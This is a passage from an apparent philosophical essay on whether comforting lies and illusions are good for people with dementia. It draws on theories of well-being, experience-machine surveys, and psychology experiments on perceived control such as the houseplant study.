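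Groll's *Medicine and Well-Being* reproduces Jaworska's example of Mrs Rogoff, who ran a successful liquor business and took care over how she appeared to others. Before a risky operation, she said she would rather die than be immobile, and she asked in writing that nobody prolong her life if she became a burden or could no longer enjoy it as she did then. She later developed dementia, and she now spends her days with her housekeeper, tells her grandchildren muddled stories that borrow their best episodes from television, cries when they leave, and says she is scared to die. Dworkin would be guided by the independence she used to prize. Jaworska thinks Mrs Rogoff has values now, and that these should guide her family.

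How this applies to Nora depends on what she still values. If she hears an aide assure another resident that her bus is coming and snaps, "Don't tell her stories," she still seems to value honesty. The lie about Tom then goes against that value, although she will never know it. If nothing like this ever happens and all she has left is her attachment to Tom, the lie doesn't serve that attachment either, because she wants Tom at the table and her daughter can give her only the belief that he is coming. On Jaworska's view, then, Nora gets real comfort from the lie but not the thing she values.

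A defender of Dworkin could reply that values expressed in dementia aren't the person's own. Carter disagrees, but makes the case for this reply by comparing dementia to a powerful hallucinogenic drug. If someone on the drug announced values that clashed with her whole character, we would not hold her to them. The comparison fails in an important respect, because the drug wears off and the person then disowns what she said, while nobody recovers from advanced dementia. If the values Nora has now are not hers, she will have no values of her own for the rest of her life.

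### Hawkins on past desires

In *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, Hawkins (2014) argues that what is good for a person is never determined by desires she no longer has. Her example is Rupina, who wrote a directive much like Margo's. Rupina disliked the thought of her life ending with a demented phase. She wasn't trying to escape distress, and she knew that some people with dementia are happy. She now has Alzheimer's disease, is content most of the time, and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. If she gets pneumonia, antibiotics will probably cure it. Hawkins thinks it would be best for Rupina to have them, and she answers three arguments for letting Rupina die.

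One argument is that Rupina was a competent, autonomous adult when she wrote the directive and can't make such decisions now. Hawkins replies that autonomy gives people authority over their choices but doesn't make them right about their own good. A person's considered desire is evidence of what is good for them, but in Rupina's case there is strong evidence to the contrary.

Another argument treats the earlier and later Rupina as parts of one life with conflicting interests, and gives priority to the earlier part. Hawkins tests this with Fariya, who spends years longing to publish her poems and then decides to become a critic. Critics in her circle don't take published poets seriously, so a friend who now arranged to publish the old poems would harm her. When we judge that this would harm her, we don't consider the young poet's interests at all. Hawkins adds that, even if people who no longer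 exist have interests, these count for little against the interests of the living, just as a charity choosing between two equally deserving people, one of whom is dead, should give its money to the living one. The argument also leaves no point of view from which anything could be good for Rupina as a whole, which is what the original question was about.

The argument that Hawkins takes most seriously is Dworkin's, that a life is better for a person if its parts fit together. She answers it with what she calls the nonalienness principle, which says, roughly:

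*Something is good in itself for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would do so if she were aware of it.*

The positive response may be pleasure, approval or something similar, so most theories of well-being can accept the principle. Hawkins also holds that anything good for a person must be good for her at some particular time. Together these claims rule out Dworkin's conclusion, because there is no time at which Rupina would welcome dying for the sake of a well-shaped life. Past desires can still help us predict what she will like. A former music teacher who has forgotten that she ever played may find it deeply satisfying when someone sits her down at a piano. But if she hated it, her past love of playing would not make it good for her.

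The principle applies differently to Nora's pleasant expectation and to her learning that Tom is dead. The expectation passes the test, since she is aware of it and likes it. Hawkins offers only a necessary condition, so passing doesn't prove that the expectation is good for her, though it would be good for her according to most theories. Learning that Tom is dead fails the test, because she responds to the news with nothing but grief.

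The harder case is the lie itself, which Nora isn't aware of. Hawkins applies the same kind of condition to harms, so the lie can be bad in itself for Nora only if she would mind it if she knew. Here we may imagine only that she becomes aware of the lie, not that her understanding is restored, as we might for Sumner's test. If Nora could still grasp for a moment that her daughter was lying, and would be hurt, the lie may already be bad for her. If she could no longer grasp it under any circumstances, we can't make her aware of it without giving her a better mind, and the principle gives us no reason to think that the lie harms her.

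### Values lost without being revised

Dworkin and Jaworska both consult a person's old values only after she has lost some general ability. For Dworkin it is the ability to see her life as a whole, and for Jaworska it is the ability to value anything or, in her later work, to care about anything. Franklin-Hall points out an odd consequence of Jaworska's version. At eighty-five, Nora still cares about Tom, so on this view her old hatred of lies has no bearing on her good. At eighty-eight she may care about nothing, and her hatred of lies would count again. It seems more sensible to ask what happened to her hatred of lies itself.

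Franklin-Hall's own proposal, the revision model, does this. We normally ignore a person's former values because she has revised them. She needn't have done so deliberately, but it must make sense to ask her why she changed her mind. A man who once meant to stay a bachelor and is now happily married can still see what he liked about staying single. Someone whose dementia has destroyed her ability to understand a value, or to feel its importance, has not revised it. As Franklin-Hall puts it, borrowing from Dennis McKerlie, "the disease changed her mind." The value is still her last real verdict on the matter, so it counts alongside whatever she cares about now.

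Some old values don't survive in practice. Some people love city life because of how it makes them feel, and the value lapses when the feeling goes. Others base their wishes on a mistaken prediction of what dementia will be like. But Franklin-Hall thinks that wishes about how other people should treat us often do last, and Nora's objection to lies looks like one of these. Whether it lasts depends on why she objected. If she only wanted reliable information so that she could run her own affairs, the reason has gone, because other people run them now. But the reason still applies, perhaps more than ever, if she thought that lying to an adult treats her like a child.

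When past and present values conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before the illness. She can see how she lives now, sympathises with what she now cares about, and knows that she is about to live that life herself. We then ask her what she wants. The Nora of ten years ago might watch one afternoon of weeping and say, "For heaven's sake, tell me he's at work." She might ask her daughter to change the subject without lying, or she might insist on the truth. The model's strength is that it allows for any of these answers, but nobody can check which one is correct, and a tired daughter may well believe the one she was hoping for.

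Franklin-Hall argues against Hawkins with the case of Jay, a dying man who abandoned his family long ago and wants his daughter's forgiveness more than anything. She leaves a message forgiving him. He hears and understands it, but he feels so wretched that it only annoys him, and he dies before he recovers. Hawkins's principle implies that her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks we should ask how Jay would have responded if he had been more himself, and calls it a short step from there to honouring values that dementia has taken away. That step seems harder to justify than he allows, because Jay still cares about being forgiven and his illness only stops him from feeling it, while Nora may no longer have any such concern.

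### Doing her good and wronging her

Nora was angry when her sister hid the diagnosis because she felt her sister had no right to do it, even though the lie had probably given Nora a few easier months. The same complaint could apply to Nora's daughter now, even if the lie about Tom is the best part of Nora's day.

Groll explains the difference with the case of Mr Johnson, a diabetic who has gangrene in one toe and refuses to let a surgeon remove it, although he could die without the operation. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but competent. Groll sees no real doubt that Mr Johnson would be better off losing the toe, but his doctors should normally respect his refusal. It would be absurd for a doctor to reply that she understood and would include the refusal in her assessment of what was good for him, because the refusal is a demand, and a demand is supposed to end that sort of assessment.

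Groll gives this right to decide to competent patients. When a patient can't decide, someone else decides for her, so Nora can't settle the matter as Mr Johnson did. But a lie can wrong someone who has no right to make medical decisions. Parents can wrong a five-year-old by lying to him, for example, even though he has no say over his medicine. So Nora may still have a claim to honesty after she loses competence. Hawkins and Franklin-Hall leave this open, since both discuss only what is good for the patient. If either convinced the daughter that the lie benefits her mother, she would still have to ask whether she may tell it.

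### Consent in advance

Now suppose that, soon after her own diagnosis, Nora told her daughter, "If I ever forget that Tom is dead, say he's at work." Her daughter has good reason to believe she meant it.

If lying wrongs people because it ignores their say in how others treat them, Nora's earlier request seems to remove the wrong. She can't withdraw it now, but a patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw her consent either, and the surgeon who operates with that consent doesn't wrong her. Someone might object that the present Nora has her own claim to honesty, which the earlier Nora had no power to give away. This objection is more plausible if we think of them almost as two people. If they are one person, as Hawkins and Franklin-Hall both assume, it is hard to see who else could have given permission.

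Nora agreed to one lie for one purpose, so her permission doesn't cover an invented pen-friend, a story that hides the sale of her house, or lies that merely make the staff's evening easier. She also consented without knowing what it would be like to live with the lie, which is Dresser's objection to directives about treatment. And consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it, but her daughter can't offer Nora the chance to withdraw without telling her that Tom is dead, which would undo the arrangement. Her daughter can at least watch for signs that Nora objects. If Nora one day says, "You're lying to me," her agreement in 2019 would be a poor answer.

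Theories of well-being disagree about whether Nora's earlier consent makes the lie better for her. Suppose two Noras have identical afternoons, with the same lie and the same two cups, but years ago one asked for the lie and the other forbade it. For Hawkins, they are equally well off if they would respond in the same way to learning of the lie. On this view, the old request is only evidence of what might soothe Nora, and after a hundred afternoons her daughter has better evidence. For Dworkin and Franklin-Hall, the Nora who forbade the lie is worse off, because it frustrates a value that still counts as hers. Consent can therefore remove a wrong on almost any theory of well-being, but consent itself makes the lie better for Nora only if her past values help determine her present good.

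### Mistakes that nobody reports

Every theory discussed here, including hedonism, gives a practical reason to care about correction, because the daughter may be wrong about what the lie does. Suppose she leaves at half past four, pleased to see her mother calm, and from five o'clock Nora stands at the window, increasingly worried because Tom is late. If Nora could trace the worry to what her daughter said, she could ask her to stop saying that Tom is coming. She can't, so her daughter will tell her the same thing tomorrow.

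A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance that a manager is wrong about what is good for someone, *h* the harm that the mistake does each day, and *q* the chance on any given day that somebody notices and puts it right. A mistake then lasts 1/*q* days on average, and the expected harm is

*p* × *h* / *q*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a mistake (*p*) is 0.2 and the harm it does each day (*h*) is 1. If the person can speak up, the chance that the mistake is corrected on any given day (*q*) might be 0.5, so it lasts two days on average and the expected harm is 0.4. If she can't, and *q* falls to 0.01, it lasts a hundred days on average and the expected harm is 20. The manager is equally careful in both cases, and the harm is fifty times greater only because she can't tell him that he is wrong.

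The manager may also have reasons not to look for problems. Franklin-Hall describes Mr Amato, who lives in a care home and has begun to walk around the common areas half undressed. His children remember how much he valued propriety. The administrators tell them that he doesn't seem to mind, so it is easiest not to worry about it. He may not mind, but it suits the administrators to say so. The best substitute for Nora's own complaints would be the judgment of somebody who sees her at five o'clock, did not choose the lie, and gains nothing from it.

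Families and friends usually have to judge what is good for such patients, as the President's Council on Bioethics' *The Limited Wisdom of Advance Directives* (2005) notes. They have one clear advantage over doctors, who, as Groll says, may never have thought about a patient before picking up her chart a few minutes earlier. Researchers can measure how well relatives know a patient's wishes. They can describe an illness to a patient who can still answer, ask which treatments she would want, ask her son the same questions in another room, and count how often the answers match.

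A high count would not by itself show that relatives know what patients want. If eight patients in ten would accept a certain treatment, relatives who always say yes will be right eight times in ten without knowing anything about the patients. Their score has to be compared with the score they would get by guessing what most people want. The patients in such a study also have to be competent, so nobody yet needs to decide for them. And a son who knows whether his mother would want a ventilator may not know whether she would want him to lie to her about her husband.

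The standard of accuracy also depends on the theory. If Dworkin is right, the daughter needs to know what Nora stood for, and the year of silence between the sisters is excellent evidence. If Dresser or Hawkins is right, she can learn very little from that year, and an aide who has known Nora for a month but sees her every evening may be a better judge. On the revision model, the daughter has to predict what the earlier Nora would say after seeing her later life. No study can check that prediction, because the only person who could confirm it can no longer answer.

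## What people say when asked

Nobody can ask Nora what she would have wanted, but several philosophers have surveyed healthy people about Nozick's imaginary machine. They wanted to replace the classroom anecdotes behind his argument. The share who choose the machine ranges from under 10 per cent to 87 per cent, depending on the story they read.

### Nozick's machine in the classroom

For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers handed out paper surveys in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students gave much the same answers.

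Weijers also asked the students for their reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 per cent of those who refused showed imaginative resistance. They rejected something the story told them to assume, for example by worrying that the machine would break down when it was stipulated to work perfectly. Another 10 per cent showed what Weijers calls overactive imagination, adding something that the story doesn't contain. The encyclopedia objects that he put students who called the machine "scary or unnatural" in this group, although its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. A further 9 per cent said that coming out every two years would be depressing. That is a sensible reply to the 1974 story, but it concerns the breaks rather than life inside the machine.

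Most students still choose reality when these faulty answers are removed. Excluding every refusal that shows imaginative resistance or overactive imagination, about 29 of the 66, and keeping all 13 acceptances without checking the reasons for them leaves about 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so about 74 per cent choose reality. The harder problem is that people may not know why they answered as they did. Weijers concedes that some of the stated reasons may be confabulations, explanations people invent afterwards for a gut reaction. A student who writes "it might break" may have refused for some better reason, and one who writes "it isn't real" may simply have disliked the idea of change.

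### People who are already plugged in

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers defines status quo bias as the irrational preference for things to remain the same. Nozick's readers presumably live in reality, so a reader who always keeps things as they are will refuse the machine however little she cares about reality. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested asking people instead whether they would leave a machine they were already in. People who refuse Nozick's offer because they value reality should want to leave.

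In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked American undergraduates who had not studied philosophy to imagine that a man comes to the door and explains that their whole life has been a computer program. *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), a blog post, quotes the next part of the scenario, in which a company apologises for connecting them by mistake. They can return to their real life, or stay connected and have the memory of the conversation removed. De Brigard varied what the students were told about life outside the program. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for the three main versions, each answered by 24 students, and Weijers's paper gives a figure for a fourth.

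| What the students learned about their real life | Return to reality | Stay in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is "not at all like" their life so far | 41% | 59% |

Some accounts, such as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's, give the 13 per cent as the result of reversing Nozick's question without mentioning the prison. The figure represents three students out of 24, and it shows only that most people would rather not be in prison. A person could value reality a great deal and still stay in the machine to avoid prison.

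The version without details of the students' real lives is the fairest comparison with Nozick's, and 54 per cent of the students who read it chose reality. With 24 students, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from a third to three quarters. De Brigard never gave Nozick's story to a comparable group, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 54 and 84 per cent comes from reversing the question and how much from asking different students.

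The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students turned down a real life that was richer than the one they had. De Brigard took this as a sign that people value their status quo, real or not, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he still cites status quo bias, along with risk aversion. But a student who moves to Monaco loses everyone she knows. She may not be ready to swap her mother for a stranger, even if her mother turns out to be a program, and that is not obviously irrational. Basil Smith made this objection in 2011 and ran his own survey of a more varied group in two countries. When going back meant starting life anew, 71 per cent stayed in the machine.

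### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the story. In his version, a stranger called Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, switching between them without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to ignore the effects on other people and say which option was best for Boris. About 55 per cent chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's original scenario.

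The majority was narrow. Weijers reports in his notes that 77 students read this story, so about 42 chose the machine and 35 chose reality. (Rowland, discussing the result, gives the number of students as 82.) In a group that small, 55 per cent is indistinguishable from an even split. Weijers concludes only that the story gives no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a conference talk, Weijers divided the shift of roughly 40 points into three parts. Tidying up Nozick's story, while still asking people about themselves, accounted for 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past equally between reality and the machine added another 12. Only the last change deals solely with the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias because the reader's own life wouldn't change. Status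 quo bias therefore accounts for between 12 and 24 points, which is a large effect but leaves much of the shift to other causes.

Weijers also changed whether people in the machine really made decisions. In the 2011 run, they "still made autonomous decisions". In the later version, it only felt that way to them, and they "didn't really do these things". In 2011, 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for Boris, so taking away real decisions seems to have lowered support for the machine by about six points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size between two groups of students in different years. But if most people thought that really making decisions was a large part of what is good for Boris, the drop would probably have been bigger.

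### Friends, family and pills

The 2018 talk also reports a new survey, which tested Smith's point about relationships. Weijers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. He offered them a permanent place in a machine with no other real people in it and no way of noticing that they were in a machine, and asked what would be best for them. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted. Of these, 68 per cent said they should accept.

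Much of the reluctance to plug into the machine seems to be reluctance to leave particular people. Weijers also claims that losing these relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because the share choosing it falls from 58 to 32 per cent. But that share measures how many people prefer reality, not how much they value it. If everybody thought reality slightly better than the machine, 100 per cent would choose it, and a small loss could reduce that figure to zero.

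In the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality, or who had felt depressed in the past week, were more likely to accept. Weijers warns that he tested many variables without correcting for their number, and in such a search a few will look important by chance.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29 per cent of their respondents would accept a machine and 53 per cent would take the pill. The pill also has a different effect, because it changes how a person feels about her life but leaves her perception of the world alone. If Ruth took it, her cheerfulness might not suit her circumstances, but she would still know that nobody reads her poems. The higher figure may mean that people mind false feelings less than false beliefs, or that they are used to taking pills and not to being plugged into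 machines. We can't tell which from the survey, because the method and the effect changed together.

### When the machine is no more pleasant

Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine than outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that a person can reject hedonism and still choose the machine for him if she thinks the extra pleasure is worth more than reality. De Brigard's results also fit this view, since many more students said they would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

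Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy either way. In the new version, half of his best experiences so far have been real, the machine will never break, and his two possible lives are equally long. Of 81 people on Mechanical Turk, 73 said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

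The form had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland anticipated the complaint and gives two replies. The first is that people who didn't care would have ticked the two boxes about equally often, but this is doubtful because of Weijers's "freebie" problem, in which even a hedonist with slight doubts would tick reality. The second reply is better. When Rowland asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most described reality as mattering in itself. These explanations could be confabulations, but anyone who rejects them for that reason should also discount those of the students who wrote that the machine might break.

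The survey results conflict less than they seem to, because participants answered different questions. Asked in Rowland's story whether the machine is as good for a person as reality, nearly everybody says no. In Weijers's version, people are about evenly divided over whether a much more pleasant machine is better on balance. The same person can, without contradiction, deny that the benefits are equal in the first case and accept that there is a net benefit in the second.

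### Are philosophers any better at this?

Most of these respondents had little or no training in philosophy. Some philosophers reply that beginners' opinions don't count for much, just as we don't ask first-year students whether a proof is valid. On this view, called the expertise defence, philosophers have learned to keep to the terms of a thought experiment and ignore what is irrelevant to it.

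In 2018, Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the experience machine thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers contradicted themselves across versions and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that showed imaginative resistance or overactive imagination. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Ben Bramble did the same in print in 2016, when he argued that the machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive, although Nozick stipulates that it can.

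This counts against the claim that training makes people follow instructions. It is weaker evidence about consistency, because people may not be answering the same question in each version. A woman who refuses the machine for herself but recommends it to a stranger may not be inconsistent, since she knows what she would be giving up and knows almost nothing about him. Philosophers' task also differs from a layperson's, because they have already read about the machine and may have taught it for years. They may remember the textbook verdict, which the encyclopedia's entry suggests is itself a source of bias.

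An expert in this field would also have to be right about what is good for people, not just consistent. We can check whether a chess player wins, but we have no similar way to check a philosopher's judgement about Boris, so neither side can show whether philosophers' answers are more accurate.

### What a majority can show

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, says that hedonists use these results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) say that the "vast majority" Nozick relied on disappears when the story is cleaned up. They are right that the majority is no longer vast, but in Weijers's own 2018 survey, 58 per cent still said that they should stay out of a private machine, which he calls a clean version of Nozick's. That is a weak basis for a theory of well-being,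 and the figure fell to 32 per cent when the family left.

If answers that shift with the wording can't count against hedonism, then the 55 per cent who chose the machine for Boris can't support it either. Most of the shifts also came with changes that might affect what is best for a person: the machine offered more pleasure, the person's friends left reality, or the life outside was a cell. Rowland's result is the hardest for a hedonist to explain, because the lives being compared are equally pleasant and the answers are nearly unanimous.

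Perhaps we should look at what people do instead of what they say. The Niskanen Center's *Choosing the Experience Machine* argues that people's actual choices show their attachment to reality better than hypothetical ones do. De Brigard similarly points to Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning in simulated experiences. These choices are real, but the people making them know where they are and can log off. We can learn little from their behaviour about someone like Ruth, who didn't know there was a choice.

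Asking people about deception directly, without the machine, may produce results that are no more consistent. Weijers says that people without philosophical training answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience in any way can make their lives go worse, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about an insult behind their backs. He has also turned the story of the two Jennys into a survey question, but like Rowland's form, it has no option for "equal".

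Many of these surveys concern people who can neither detect nor correct their situation. Boris, like anyone who accepts the private machine of 2018, will never leave his machine and will think he is in reality. But in each case somebody makes an informed choice beforehand. None of these researchers asked one group about a machine with an exit and another group about the same machine without one, so their figures can't show whether people think the power to leave matters.

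De Brigard's story comes closest to Ruth's situation, because the company connected the person without asking and kept them connected for their whole life so far. But the students answered after the man in sunglasses had told them the truth and offered them a way out. He asked what they wanted to do next and didn't ask whether their lives up to that Saturday had been good for them, which is the question that matters for someone who never gets such a visit.

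## Experiments on false beliefs that help

The students in De Brigard's survey only imagined being deceived, but psychologists have also deceived people, mildly and briefly, and measured the effects. Much of this work concerns a person's belief that she has some control over something unpleasant that is happening to her. An experimenter can give her this belief without changing what happens to her, so if she then fares better than someone who lacks it, the belief is probably the reason.

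### Pain that nobody could control

In 1970 Geer, Davison and Gatchel led people to believe that their own reactions were shortening the electric shocks they received, although the experimenters were shortening the shocks for everyone. A later brain-imaging experiment used the same design with painful heat. Two groups received the same series of painful stimuli, but one group believed they could control the pain by what they did and the other believed they could not. The group that believed they had control was less anxious. They also had less activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and more in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward.

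*Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans* reports similar differences for noise. Ten healthy volunteers heard 100-decibel noise on two days, controllable on one and uncontrollable on the other. After the uncontrollable noise they rated themselves more helpless, tense, unhappy, anxious and depressed, and their blood contained more of a hormone that drives the body's stress response. The sample was small. Also, because each volunteer went through both conditions, those who had control first may have been upset at losing it rather than at simply not having it. The heat experiment avoided this problem by using separate groups.

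A false belief in control can make a painful hour less distressing. *Controllability and human stress* (1979), a review of earlier experiments, offers an explanation it calls the minimax hypothesis. A person who thinks she controls the pain believes that her relief comes from a stable source, her own response, so she counts on being able to keep the worst future danger as small as possible. A person without control may get just as much relief, but she has no guarantee that it will continue. The review finds the evidence largely consistent with this hypothesis, and fully consistent if we also assume that unpleasant events hurt less when a person is relaxed.

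If the hypothesis is right, the belief calms people by changing what they expect to happen, and a false belief is dangerous because that expectation may be wrong. Suppose two neighbours believe their smoke alarms work, but one alarm has a dead battery. Both sleep equally well until there is a fire, when only one of them is warned. Subjects in the experiments get the calm without the danger, because experimenters limit how bad the pain can get.

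### A stop button that worked

The psychologists Jerome Singer and David Glass also studied control, but they did not deceive the people in their best-known experiment about their control. In *Making Your World More Livable*, they describe two groups who worked while listening to identical noise. One group could press a button to stop the noise if it became too much, and most of them finished without pressing it. Afterwards, in the quiet, the people without a button made mistakes in reading and arithmetic, gave up easily when frustrated, and were unwilling to do favours. The people with the button did almost none of this.

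The people who left the button alone were right to believe they could stop the noise, because pressing the button would have stopped it. Their belief was therefore not a helpful illusion, even though the button never changed what they heard. Whether a person has control is separate from whether they believe they have it, so there are four possible combinations.

| | She believes she has control | She believes she has none |
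|---|---|---|
| She has control | Noise with a working stop button | Noise with a working button that nobody has told her about |
| She has no control | Heat or shocks that she thinks she can affect | Noise without a button |

A dead button would have worked as well as the live one for anyone who never pressed it, because nothing in the session would have been different. People who did press it would have found out at once that it was dead, and they would have gone on hearing the noise. The live button stopped the noise, so if many people pressed it, some of its benefit may have come from a quieter session.

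The two buttons still differ in what the person is doing. A woman who puts up with the noise is letting it continue only if her button works. If it doesn't, she thinks she is letting the noise continue, but it would continue whatever she did. This is a small failure of actual agency, of the same kind as Ines's victory over an opponent scripted to lose, and an arithmetic test afterwards could not detect it.

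Singer and Glass also found that people's complaints are a poor guide to what harms them. People exposed to loud noise at regular intervals complained about it but had no after-effects, while people exposed to mild noise at unpredictable intervals said it didn't bother them but did have after-effects. Singer and Glass saw a similar pattern in apartment buildings on a platform over a busy highway. Residents of the lower floors, where the traffic was loudest, thought their homes no noisier than residents of the upper floors did. But children on the lower floors were worse at telling apart words such as "gear" and "beer", and they read less well. Families on different floors may also differ in income, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. Somebody who managed noise by watching for complaints would have silenced the loud regular noise and missed the mild unpredictable noise that caused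 after-effects.

### Knowing what comes next

A person who controls an event can usually predict it too, and the prediction may be what helps her. Singer and Glass found that regular noise was harmless even to people who had no control over it. Geer and Maisel (1972) addressed this problem in *Evaluating the effects of the prediction-control confound*, two years after the shock experiment. Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, quote Richard Schulz on the same problem. In 1976 Schulz had studied nursing-home residents who could or could not schedule the visits they received. A resident who books a visitor for Tuesday has some control, but she also has something to look forward to all weekend. Comparing her with a resident who knows the day but did not choose it would help to separate the effects of control and prediction.

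Langlois and colleagues also separated control from choice. Their participants believed that an envelope would decide whether they worked on a task for a short or a long time. Either the participant or the experimenter picked the envelope, and the envelopes contained either different times or the same time. Someone who picks between two envelopes with the same time inside has a choice but no control, because she will work equally long either way. People often manage others' feelings in everyday life with choices like this, as when a parent asks a child whether he wants to brush his teeth before or after putting on his pyjamas.

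More control doesn't always make people calmer. Psychologists distinguish three kinds of control: doing something about an unpleasant event, thinking about it differently, and having a say in what happens. Experiments have found that one kind can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of another, depending on the circumstances. In the heat experiment, one kind of belief calmed people in one setting, so we shouldn't expect every added choice to do the same.

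### The houseplant study

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, studied a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. They suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost nothing left to decide. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. These residents were free to make choices, and each had a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for the residents, and the staff made the decisions and watered the plants. Questionnaires and observations showed that the residents with more responsibility became more alert, took part in more activities, and had a greater sense of well-being.

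World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* gives figures for happiness one week before the administrator's talk and three weeks after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsibility (fourth floor) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
| Staff responsible (second floor) | 5.99 | 5.84 | −0.15 |

The two changes differed by about half a point, which was statistically significant. But residents on the fourth floor were already happier by 0.32 before the experiment began. The figures also cover only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51 per cent, and those who didn't respond may have fared differently.

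Langer and Rodin chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor one of two talks. In Hall's *Hotels and houseplants*, a critic of Langer's work objects that they should have randomly assigned individual residents instead, because one floor may get more sun or have kinder nurses. Comparing how much residents changed, rather than how they were at the end, deals with some of this, since a sunny floor is sunny both before and after the talk. It doesn't help if a popular nurse left one floor during the four weeks between measurements. Langer and Rodin used whole floors to keep neighbours from comparing what they had been told.

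Langer and Rodin went back eighteen months later and reported that the benefits had lasted and that fewer of the residents with more responsibility had died. The finding about deaths made the study famous, but they had miscalculated it. A correction in the same journal changed the test statistic from *z* = 3.14 to *z* = 1.73 and called for a more cautious interpretation. If the treatment had no effect on survival, about one in 600 such studies would produce a result at least as extreme as the first figure, in either direction, and about one in twelve would produce one at least as extreme as the corrected figure. According to Hall, the original paper has more than 900 citations and the correction has perhaps three.

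Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, while the psychologist James Coyne says that any effect was probably spurious and disappeared in the correction. Coyne's "probably" is the better judgement, because a study of 91 elderly people could easily miss a real difference in deaths. In *Psych science* (Tollefsrud, 2014), an exchange on a mailing list for psychology teachers, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie was less critical. He reread both papers and found no serious errors. He noted that the people who rated the residents did not know which group each resident was in, and that the deaths had surprised the researchers, but he still wanted a replication. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, a small study, gave the two kinds of message to groups of only fourteen.

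The houseplant study did not test an illusion, because the residents on the fourth floor had real choices and real plants. They also heard an encouraging talk from the person who ran the home, and the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from making decisions and how much from hearing that they were capable of it. The smaller study has the same limitation, because its residents also got real opportunities to exercise control. Neither study is evidence that the talk would help residents who were denied the choices.

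Some of Langer's later work does isolate a belief. In one experiment that Hall describes, 47 people with type 2 diabetes played simple video games for ninety minutes beside a clock that ran at half speed, normal speed or double speed. Their blood sugar reportedly fell according to the time on the clock. Each group had only about sixteen people, so a few unusual results could account for this. Stress also affects blood sugar, and an afternoon that seems to drag may be stressful. When Hall wrote, nobody had published an independent replication.

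The best-known of these studies involved information that was presumably true. Langer and a colleague told some of 84 hotel room attendants that their work met official recommendations for exercise. Four weeks later, these women had lower weight and blood pressure than the attendants who were not told this, apparently without exercising more. An attempted replication in 2011 found no significant difference between informed and uninformed attendants. Claims that a belief changes the body directly have much weaker support than the claim that believing one has control reduces anxiety.

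### Flattering beliefs and feedback

Outside the laboratory, people mostly manage their own illusions. Psychologists have long held that most people overestimate themselves, their control over their lives, and their prospects. Taylor and Brown argued in 1988 that such positive illusions support mental health, but Colvin and Block disputed this.

This claim is harder to test than the one about pain, because no experimenter has given people the belief. A researcher first has to show that the belief is false. A woman who thinks she drives better than most people may be right, as many drivers are. If people who think highly of themselves are also happier, their high opinion may have made them happier, their happiness may have led them to judge themselves more kindly, or both may come from a life that is going well. The researcher needs a separate measure of driving skill to compare equally good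 drivers who rate themselves differently. Even then, the researcher would not know whether the rating or the happiness came first.

Hawkins grants that positive illusions are common and often useful, and gives two conditions that make them useful. First, they have to fit with a person's many true beliefs, which is possible because they exaggerate something real. A moderately funny man may think he is very funny, but a man with no patience will not usually think he is patient. Second, the illusions must respond to feedback. If the moderately funny man sees that nobody is laughing, he will think a little less of his wit, though he may still overrate it. Hawkins says the delusions of mental illness, which fail these conditions, are not useful in the same way.

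A simple model shows how much depends on feedback. Suppose that Ines, the chess player, overrates herself. Each week, wishful thinking adds *u* points to the gap between the rating she thinks she deserves and the one she does deserve, and her results remove a fraction *f* of whatever gap there was. If the gap is *g* this week, next week it will be

(1 − *f*) × *g* + *u*.

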